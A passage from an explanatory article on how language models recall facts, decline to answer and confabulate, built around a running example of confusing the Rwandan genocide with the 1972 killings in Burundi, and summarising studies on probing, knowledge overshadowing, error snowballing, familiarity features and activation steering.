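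Newer tests support the outline of this account but not every detail. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 models. Its main comparison covered four models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The GPT and Llama models relied on early MLPs, as expected, but early attention layers mattered more in a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. One method did not confirm this difference, and the researchers had to disable five layers at a time to see it clearly. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) also places recall early, mainly in the first seven of 28 layers, based on measures such as the size of the activations. These measures show which layers are active during recall, but not which ones cause the answer.

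Outsiders can't inspect the activations of frontier models, so the evidence comes from the models' answers. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without written-out reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It let models trained to reason recover 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

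GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. The three-step account suggests a possible reason. "Where did the genocide against the Tutsi take place?" gives the model a specific event to retrieve information about, whereas "Which genocide took place in Rwanda?" gives it a country, about which it has stored far more, and it has to pick out the event from all of that.

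### How models encode places and years

A model's activations encode approximate locations and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. On names the probes had not seen, predictions from the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in location and 84% of the variation in year of death. More complex probes did little better. Predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which fits with models gathering information at the subject's tokens in early layers.

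A probe could get such results without any map inside the model. If the model had a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn during training where each country lies. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all of a country's places out of a probe's training data, then had the probe locate them. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would score 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error, which went from 0.115 to 0.119. The evidence for a continuous scale is therefore better for time than for place.

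A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model uses date information by changing one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose activation rises or falls with an artwork's release date. They gave the model the name of a famous song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron at different values. Changing only this neuron could change the decade the model predicted. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that early layers encode mainly the numerical size of a year, while deeper layers relate it to a reference time.

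On a map of this kind, Rwanda and Burundi would lie almost on top of each other, as would 1993 and 1994, so a small disturbance could be enough to turn one into the other. But 1972 is 22 years too early for the Rwandan genocide, and it is the exact year of the mass killing in Burundi. A blurred timeline would more often give 1992 or 1996. "Burundi, 1972" therefore suggests that the model has retrieved a different event, whereas "Burundi, 1994" could easily be the right event placed in the neighbouring country. None of the datasets consisted of wars or massacres, so applying the results to such events is an extrapolation.

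### When a better-known event displaces a lesser-known one

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the open model OLMo to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They call this error knowledge overshadowing, in which one part of the prompt is so strongly associated with a common answer that the model neglects the rest of the prompt.

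To measure the effect, they fine-tuned models on made-up events with randomly chosen future years, which the models could not have learned before. They did the same with events and places. In each dataset, one kind of prompt was between 10 and 100 times as common as a similar prompt with a different answer. They then calculated

relative hallucination rate = *P*(common answer | rare prompt) / *P*(common answer | common prompt).

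A rate of 100% means the model gives the common answer equally often to both prompts.

| Model | Years, 10:1 | Years, 100:1 | Places, 10:1 | Places, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 45.7% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 24.0% | 45.9% | 28.8% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 16.5% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 60.0% |

Most of the same researchers later trained models on random sequences of tokens to find out how fast the rate grows. In Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, the rate follows

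*R*(*P*) = *α* log(*P* / *P*₀),

where *P* is how many times as common the dominant prompt is, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of *P* therefore adds the same amount to the rate. The law can hold only over a limited range, since the rate can't keep growing forever, and the experiments covered ratios from 2 to 100.

The rate grows in the same way with the relative length *L*, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by that of the part that distinguishes it. Only "Hutu" distinguishes "The genocide against the Hutu took place in" from the same prompt about the Tutsi, so *L* is 8/1 = 8, counting each word as one token. Adding the year, as in "The 1972 genocide against the Hutu took place in", makes two of the nine words distinctive and lowers *L* to 4.5. By this law, a mix-up should then be less likely.

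For this pair of events, though, overshadowing mostly predicts the opposite error to the one in the running example. The genocide in Rwanda is much better known than the killings in Burundi, so overshadowing should lead a model asked about the killing of Hutu in 1972 to answer "Rwanda, 1994". It could produce "Burundi, 1972" only if something, such as fine-tuning on an archive about Burundi, had made the killings in Burundi more prominent in the model's training than the genocide in Rwanda.

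Both studies also found that larger models make more of these errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger generalisation, which helps with common patterns but hurts with rare exceptions. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the training data were small and artificial. A frontier model's training data mention the two genocides in many different sentences, so the model has far more than one word to distinguish them by.

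### Co-occurrence in place of the true relation

A model can also associate words that often appear together without getting the relation between them right. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of "Lion King", which makes "Elton John" more likely to follow. This kind of association explains the running example better than overshadowing does. True accounts of 1972 often contain the words "genocide", "Tutsi" and "Burundi" close together, because the army that did the killing was under Tutsi control. In the question, only the word "against" marks the Tutsi as the victims. A model that gave this word too little weight could answer with the wrong genocide, even if every sentence it had learned from was true.

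Frontier models make comparable errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a life that could belong to either scientist, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning turned off. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

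Models made many of these errors despite knowing the relevant facts. In the cases where a model chose the wrong scientist, it had answered both separate questions correctly 36 to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. It had answered both wrongly in at most 5.5% of these cases. With more reasoning, the error rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 23.9% to 6.2%, while Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%.

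Hu and colleagues explain such errors as learned associations that override what the prompt says. In their model, a wrong answer *y*ₛ competes with the right answer *y*ᵣ, and approximately

*P*(*y*ₛ) / *P*(*y*ᵣ) ≳ (*π*ₛ / *π*ᵣ) · (*c*ₛ / *c*ᵣ).

Here *π* is how often the cue and the relation behind each answer occurred together in pretraining, and *c* is how strongly that combination favours its answer. If both combinations favour their answers equally and the misleading one was three times as common, the wrong answer is at least about three times as likely as the right one. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two answers. That is a strong assumption, since the near-perfect results with profiles show how much information in the prompt can help. Hu and colleagues accept that strong evidence can outweigh an association, and they could not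 measure *π* because they had no access to the training data.

They tested whether the models simply give the more famous name. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61.3% of the questions, judging by the length, views and links of their Wikipedia pages. Every model made fewer errors on these questions than on the others. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the rest. So a large model doesn't necessarily recall a famous event in place of an obscure one. Associations with particular details, such as an institution or an award, seem to matter more, although this test doesn't show which ones.

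The same approach would work for the two genocides. One could describe mass killings of mostly Tutsi victims in a small country in the African Great Lakes region, and have the model choose between Rwanda in 1994 and Burundi in 1972. One would also ask it separately who the main victims were in each case. If the model answered both questions correctly but still chose Burundi, it would have failed to apply a fact it could recall.

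### The language of the question

A model can also give different answers to the same question in different languages. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, put factual questions to four open models in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Each model answered every question 20 times per language, half of them at temperature 0.8 and half at 1.2. Manev then compared the distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions *A* and *B* with average *M*, this is

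√(½ KL(*A* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*B* ‖ *M*)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same frequencies in both languages and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was largest for people's occupations, at 0.41, and smallest for capitals, at 0.13. Not every difference is an error, since a person can have two occupations and the answers in different languages may name different ones.

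Manev also tried to make one of the models, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. In eight of nine comparisons, telling it to take the perspective of someone from the relevant group brought its answers closer to those it gave in the other language. The model must therefore have had access to many of these answers in English too, and the language of the question influenced which one it gave.

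The country and year of a famous genocide are more like a capital than an occupation, so a model's answers about them should change little between languages. Its answers about the death toll, on which sources disagree, could change more. Manev did not test French, Kinyarwanda or Kirundi, in which much of the local writing about Rwanda and Burundi appears. If a model answered "Rwanda, 1994" in English and "Burundi, 1972" in French, that would show that it had stored the right answer but the French question had led it to a different one.

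### How one wrong token commits the rest

Whatever makes "Burundi" more likely, random sampling can turn a small probability into a completely wrong answer. The probability of the whole answer is

*P*(Burundi, 1972) = *P*(Burundi) · *P*(1972 | Burundi).

In the earlier example with invented numbers, "Rwanda" was 15 times as likely as "Burundi". If these are the only two candidates, the model writes "Burundi" once in 16 attempts. Suppose that after "Burundi", "1972" has a probability of 80%. One answer in 20 will then be "Burundi, 1972", even if the model would almost never write 1972 when asked for the year alone.

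In longer answers, the first error can lead to several more. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, which tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, flight connections and US senators. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. Asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a new conversation, it correctly gave Hale's college as Bowdoin. When asked separately about their own false justifications, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

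Higher temperatures hardly changed the error rates. Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed every error on the senator questions, because they no longer gave an answer first and then tried to justify it. Today's reasoning models think step by step by default. But an error within the reasoning can also lead a model to make further false claims in support of it. When step-by-step answers were still wrong, they usually contained false claims that the model rejected when asked about them separately.

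In a newer study, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors follow one another in ordinary long answers. He divided answers from open Qwen3 models into separate claims and checked each one. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported. The rate was 1.08 times as high after an unsupported claim, which implies about 80%. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 29% after a supported claim and 1.71 times as high after an unsupported one, which implies about 50%.

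Some of this clustering could occur because the difficult parts of a topic appear together in an answer. To test this, Chakrabarti also made the model less likely, after an error, to choose words whose probability was unusually different from the one a stronger model assigned. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35 to 74% in six models, so errors seem to cause further errors. But the correction relies on the stronger model's probabilities, and part of the reduction may come from information in those probabilities.

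The figures don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, at least as a general claim. On one set of long answers, the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, had a much lower estimated error rate than the smallest throughout, although its rate rose faster. It rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, a relative increase of 153%, while the smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72%, an increase of 14%.

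In the running example, "Burundi" would lead the model to "1972", and then could lead to further errors. If the user asked who was responsible, the model would have to reconcile Tutsi victims with the 1972 killings, which a Tutsi-controlled army carried out. It could detect the contradiction and correct itself, or it could make the story consistent by inventing a Hutu government that ordered the massacre.

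## How a model decides whether to answer or say it does not know

A chat model can produce a plausible country and year for an event it never learned about, so it needs a separate mechanism for declining to answer. Whether it declines depends partly on whether the name in the question is familiar. Researchers have found internal signals of familiarity in several models, and changing them can make a model decline or answer. But a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question, and tests from 2026 suggest that the best-known of these signals has little effect at its ordinary strength.

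### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such signals in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's open Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had each model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

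They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at the last token of each name. To find features that respond to unfamiliar names, they calculated a separation score for each feature,

*s* = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known),

where *f* is the share of names on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. Each feature got a separate score for players, films, cities and songs, and its lowest score determined its rank, so a feature had to work for all four to rank highly. For familiar names, they reversed the subtraction.

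In the smaller Gemma model, the top feature for familiar names responds to "LeBron James", and the top feature for unfamiliar names responds to "Wilson Brown", an invented player. The feature for unfamiliar names also responds to altered versions of famous titles, such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. This fits the account that early layers gather information about the subject during recall.

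### What changing these features does

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models and tested them in the chat versions, which Google had also trained to decline some questions. They asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the direction for unfamiliar names to the residual stream, the model declined to answer almost all of them. When they altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write in that direction, it declined much less often than usual.

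The same direction made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born, although it otherwise gave the right city. The direction for familiar names could have the opposite effect. Asked when Wilson Brown was born, the unaltered model replied that it lacked this information. With the direction added, it invented an answer, describing him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. This effect was less reliable than the first, because adding the direction reduced the overall number of refusals only slightly. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

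The features also affect recall. In the smaller Gemma model, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry attributes from the name to the last token. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the direction for unfamiliar names reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the direction for familiar names increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to decline and also leave it with fewer attributes to build an answer from.

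To check whether adding any feature's direction would change attention as much, Ferrando and colleagues compared these features with ten random ones. The top feature for familiar names raised attention significantly more than all ten random features did in both Gemma models, and more than seven did in Llama. The top feature for unfamiliar names lowered attention more than nine random features did in the smaller Gemma model and more than all ten did in Llama. In the larger Gemma model, it lowered attention more than only one did, while the second-ranked feature lowered it more than nine did.

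### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a fuller mechanism in the chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, unless features for known entities suppress the circuit.

Researchers asked a chat model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not know, and it apologised and said it had no record of him. The apology came from a group of features that promote declining to answer and appear to be active whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball". The default of declining seems to come from post-training. When the researchers gave the same model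 a plain sentence about Batkin to complete, without the chat format, it named pickleball.

A simplified version of the circuit is a sum,

*D* = *b* + *u* − *k*,

where *b* is the constant push towards declining, *u* the activity of the features for unfamiliar names and *k* that of the features for familiar ones. If *D* is high, the model declines.

Some experiments supported this account. Boosting the features for known answers during the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' ordinary values. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

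Experiments on a much smaller open model, Qwen3-1.7B, give further evidence that declining is partly separate from knowledge. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) identifies a direction in the model's activations that affects how an answer begins. Adding this direction made most confabulated answers open with words typical of a refusal, but the model went on to decline in only about a third of these cases. Forcing the same opening words without changing any activations led it to decline in the same proportion of cases. Subtracting the direction turned most refusals into confabulations and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control whether the model starts to decline, rather than which facts it can recall.

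### A familiar name without the fact

The simplified sum does not depend on which fact the user wants. A name can therefore be familiar enough to suppress the default "I don't know" even if the model never learned the fact in question, and the model will then guess.

When Anthropic researchers asked a model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the features for known people and known answers were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

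A model can be familiar with a name without knowing a particular fact about its bearer, because it may see the name in thousands of passages that never mention that fact. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces a set of models and tools for tracing knowledge back to training text, reports that a model's success on a question depended more closely on how many passages mentioned both the subject and the answer than on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

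Small models can recognize a famous name without being able to give reliable facts about the person. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Probes on the models' activations could tell famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Brzezinka then asked each model five times who each athlete was. Under strict grading, the smallest model answered correctly all five times for none of the famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Under more lenient grading, which allowed omissions and truncated answers, those counts rose to 6 and 33. The small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

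Some errors about familiar subjects closely resemble successful recall. For example, a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago can lead it to say correctly that he taught law there or falsely that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such errors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if its predictions changed more than those for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise.

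The Llama model's associated errors involved much the same internal activity as its correct answers, while unassociated errors looked different. The objection that a model produces true and false answers by the same process therefore seems to hold fairly well for associated errors such as "Chicago", but less well for a guess about someone the model has never heard of.

The mix of errors varied with popularity. Among the least-viewed subjects, 5% of the Llama model's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors on the least-viewed subjects and 29% on the most-viewed. Their share may be higher, because the threshold was an average, so some correct answers must also have fallen below it.

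It is also harder to train models to decline questions that produce associated errors. Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline questions that produced one kind of error while still answering the questions they had got right. Models trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of the questions that produce them, while models trained on associated errors refused only 33%.

### Familiar atrocities and missing dates

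Naming a well-known atrocity is likely to have the same effect as naming a well-known person. Many texts give the country and year of the genocide against the Tutsi, but far fewer give the day the killing reached a particular town. If a user asks for that day, the name of the genocide could suppress the model's tendency to decline even though it barely learned the date. The model would then probably give a day between April and July 1994, which would look plausible because the surrounding details are right.

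For "Burundi, 1972", familiarity explains only why the model answered at all. The question contains a familiar name, which would weaken the default of saying it does not know, whether the model then recalled Rwanda or Burundi. Which country it names depends on the associations that compete during recall.

Ferrando and colleagues did not test historical events, so applying their findings to history is an extrapolation. Kazei's results are more directly relevant because his 784 questions cover history as well as science, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. Of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, it got two thirds wrong and declined none. For instance, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor.

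Nearly all the questions about later events named a year, so the model may have declined because the date was recent, rather than because it detected a gap in its knowledge. A year such as 1972 would not prompt it to decline for that reason. A larger model may behave differently, but one could test it the same way, by asking about well-known and little-known details of the same massacre and counting how often it declines to answer each kind of question.

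### How well models know what they know

Under simple conditions, a model can learn how much it knows about a subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025), researchers trained models on people's diary entries and then asked for all the entries by one person. A model that didn't know how many entries it had learned would stop too early or invent more. All the model families could do the task when the models were large enough, but the size needed varied between families.

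Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares models' statements about 600 Wikidata entities, grouped by popularity. Recall here is the share of known facts that a model states, and precision is the share of its statements that are correct. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% for the least popular entities to 39% for the most popular, while its precision rose only from 76% to 79%. One would expect this pattern if the model stated less when it knew less. DeepSeek V3.2 was less selective, with precision of 51% for the least popular entities and 63% for the most popular. Neither result measures the models' confidence, and even GPT-5.4 got about a fifth of its statements about the most popular entities wrong.

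Models are also worse at checking statements about subjects they know less about. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected a larger share of false sentences in areas where they could answer more questions correctly. Models are therefore least able to correct their own errors about obscure events, which are also the events they most often get wrong.

A model's answers about its own knowledge often don't match its internal signals. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model a yes-or-no question, "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song. It favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, although its features distinguished many of them from known ones. Adding the direction for familiar names pushed it slightly further towards "yes", so the signal influences the model's stated confidence somewhat but doesn't determine it.

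The Polish models had an even larger gap between signal and behaviour. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and declined only twice. The prompt required a one-sentence answer, which may have made declining less likely, but with the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka concludes that the Polish models' failure to decline comes from their tuning rather than from a missing signal.

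Models can also abstain on questions they could answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models sometimes chose "Unknown" on questions where guessing between the other options would be right half the time. When the researchers asked these questions again without the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% right. If the models guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, they knew about a third of the answers, so many of their abstentions were reasonable. Yet they attributed at least 94.6% of the abstentions to unanswerable questions rather than to their own limits.

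### Do the features track knowledge or fame?

Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by what the model could recall about them, not by how famous they were. But models recall the most about famous entities, so a feature that responds only to fame could still get a high score. Even a feature that tracks what the model knows may have little influence on whether it answers.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the top two features in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model and confirmed that they distinguish known from unknown entities, though imperfectly. On 800 new entities, the AUROC was 0.87 for the feature that detects familiar names and 0.75 for the one that detects unfamiliar names. AUROC is the probability that a feature correctly ranks a random pair of one known and one unknown entity, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering the model strongly by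 adding the direction for unfamiliar names raised its refusal rate on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%.

However, the vector in that experiment was about twice as long as the residual stream vector and pushed the feature far beyond its ordinary values. Che and Li therefore also set the feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its ordinary range. This raised the share of declined questions by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature beyond that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points.

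In another experiment, researchers exchanged feature values within 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown one. The model declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the value of the feature for unfamiliar names into the questions about known entities reproduced 12% of this difference, or about 3 points. Copying the value of the feature for familiar names reproduced 5%. Copying values in the opposite direction removed 7% of the difference for the unfamiliar-name feature and 20% for the familiar-name feature. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

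Another test changed only the name used for an entity. Across 500 pairs of names, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" for the video game, than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream vector from the question with the common name recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the value of the feature for familiar names recovered none. The activations at the name therefore contained something that helped recall, but this feature did not carry it.

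A single feature may be a poor measure of familiarity. Che and Li also tried the average difference between activations for known and unknown entities, which combines information from many features. In Llama 3.1, copying this average from unknown to known entities reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but copying it from known to unknown entities removed only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Llama's second figure may be low because other parts of the model carry the same information and compensate when it is missing at the entity's name.

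Other work also distinguishes detecting an unfamiliar name from acting on it. Che and Li cite a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues in which one direction identified invented names and a different one made the model decline to answer. They also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering single features did not improve calibration.

Brzezinka's results suggest that the signal reflects how familiar a name is more than what the model knows about it. Probes distinguished famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, so they were not just detecting odd invented names. But they were inconsistent at predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly, with AUROCs ranging from 0.58, close to chance, to 0.93 in the comparisons with enough data.

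Some models may have a better signal than others for whether they can answer a particular question. Kazei predicted whether models would answer correctly, comparing probes of the models' activations with simple classifiers that used only the text of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on his own questions, the activations improved predictions by at most 3 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two public sets of trivia questions, and most of the signal carried over from one set to another. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had answered confidently but wrongly, which might have strengthened this signal. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

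## Steering a model towards or away from confabulation

Some researchers steer a model along its internal directions for familiar and unfamiliar names. Others use the difference between the model's activations when it makes something up and when it doesn't as a steering vector. These vectors change how often small chat models confabulate, mainly by changing how readily they reject a false premise or admit ignorance. The effect varies a great deal between models and between questions.

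### Making and using a steering vector

The first step is to collect contrasting pairs of texts. In one common design, both texts in a pair contain the same question with two possible answers, labelled A and B, and only the letter at the end differs. One letter stands for an answer that goes along with a fiction, the other for an answer that rejects it. Researchers run both texts through the model, record the residual stream at the final letter in one chosen layer, and average the differences over all pairs:

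*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻).

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *h*ᵢ⁺ is the activation vector for the text that accepts the fiction in pair *i*, and *h*ᵢ⁻ is the vector for the text that rejects it. Averaging should cancel differences between questions, such as topic, and keep what the accepting answers have in common.

When the model writes a new answer, the software changes the vector *h* in that layer to

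*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

at each token the model generates. A positive *α* pushes the model towards confabulation and a negative one pushes it away.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Take three pairs with invented numbers:

| Pair | Accepts the fiction | Rejects it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

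The average difference is *v* = (2, 1). A user asks why the genocide against the Tutsi in Burundi began in 1972, and the model's activations are *h* = (3, 2). Suppose the later layers reject a premise whenever the two activations add up to less than 4. Here they add up to 5, so the unsteered model explains an event that never happened. With *α* = −1, *h*′ is (1, 1), the sum is 2, and the model rejects the premise. It does so for any *α* below −1/3, the value at which the sum, 5 + 3*α*, equals 4.

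Suppose also that the model can recall "Rwanda" only if the second number is above 0.5. At *α* = −1 that number is 1, so the model rejects the premise and names Rwanda. At *α* = −2 it is 0, so the model still rejects the premise but can't name the right country. Averaging does not prevent this side effect, because the second number also differed between accepting and rejecting answers.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises other ways to build the vector. The simplest method uses a single pair of prompts and adds the difference at one token. Another trains a probe on each attention head and selects the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones. A third replaces the average with the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which they vary most. Steering with sparse autoencoder features has not shown a clear advantage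 over these methods.

### The Marauder's Map and the First World War

The best-known early experiment on hallucination is in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023). They made vectors for seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. An early version of the paper covers hallucination in most detail. For hallucination, they used 2,162 pairs of true and fictional statements on 13 topics, including history, law, medicine and the programming language Python. One true statement was that the Zimmermann Telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico, was a factor in the United States entering the First World War. The fictional version replaced the telegram with the Marauder's Map from the Harry Potter books.

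The researchers turned such fictions into four types of question. A direct question asked whether the map had played a role. An assumption-based question took the map's role for granted and asked for evidence. An allusion-based question referred to a nonexistent earlier conversation about the map. A conversational question included a short dialogue in which the assistant had already agreed that the map was instrumental.

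They also compared three ways to make the vector. Refusal steering used only questions about fictions and contrasted rejecting the questions with answering them. A second method averaged this vector with one from valid questions, which the model should answer, to keep it from refusing everything. Dual-input contrast presented a valid and an invalid question together and contrasted right combinations of answering and refusing with wrong ones.

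Steering at layer 15, among other layers, had a large effect on the 13-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers. Refusal steering made the model reject more invalid questions as *α* increased. The averaged vector seemed to increase refusals whether the researchers added or subtracted it, so it can't simply have moved the model between accepting and rejecting questions. Dual-input contrast worked well on multiple-choice questions, and the activations it compared were easy to separate, but it failed when the model had to write free-text answers, as it does for ordinary users. Refusal steering worked in both formats.

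The results also differed between the two models. Alex Turner, a co-author, wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the hallucination vector seemed very helpful with the smaller model. A multiplier of −2.5 reduced made-up answers, although the model refused slightly more valid questions. Turner called the results for the larger model "very confusing" and could not say whether the analysis had gone wrong or the technique did not work on that model.

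The revised paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in 2024 under the same title, with the first author's name given as Rimsky. The abstract still mentions factual and hallucinatory responses, but the main text no longer includes the comparison of the three methods. Hallucination is now one of seven behaviours in a common set of tests, with new multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote.

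In these tests, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the hallucinating option an average probability of 54% without steering, 42% with the vector subtracted and 78% with it added. Instructing the model not to hallucinate, without steering, lowered the probability to 47%. The smaller model also wrote free-text answers, which GPT-4 rated for hallucination on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.28 without steering, 2.60 with the vector subtracted and 3.84 with it added.

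Steering away from hallucination also worsened the larger model's performance on a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, though Panickssery and colleagues consider the effect insignificant. They gave the model 570 questions from the test, each with two options. Subtracting the hallucination vector reduced the average probability of the right answer from 63% to 57%. Since guessing would score 50%, the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing.

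### More objections, but no new facts

In one example from the early version, the prompt claimed that Python lists can predict future elements. Without steering, the model answered as if this were true. With refusal steering, the model apologised and explained that lists have no such ability.

Another prompt contained the false claim that the Lorenz curve shows the distribution of ice cream flavours or pizza toppings, and a question about the curve's axes. The steered model correctly replied that the curve shows the distribution of wealth or income, but in the same sentence it confabulated the axes, naming them as the "Lorenz Index" and the Gini coefficient. The real axes are the cumulative share of the population and the cumulative share of income or wealth.

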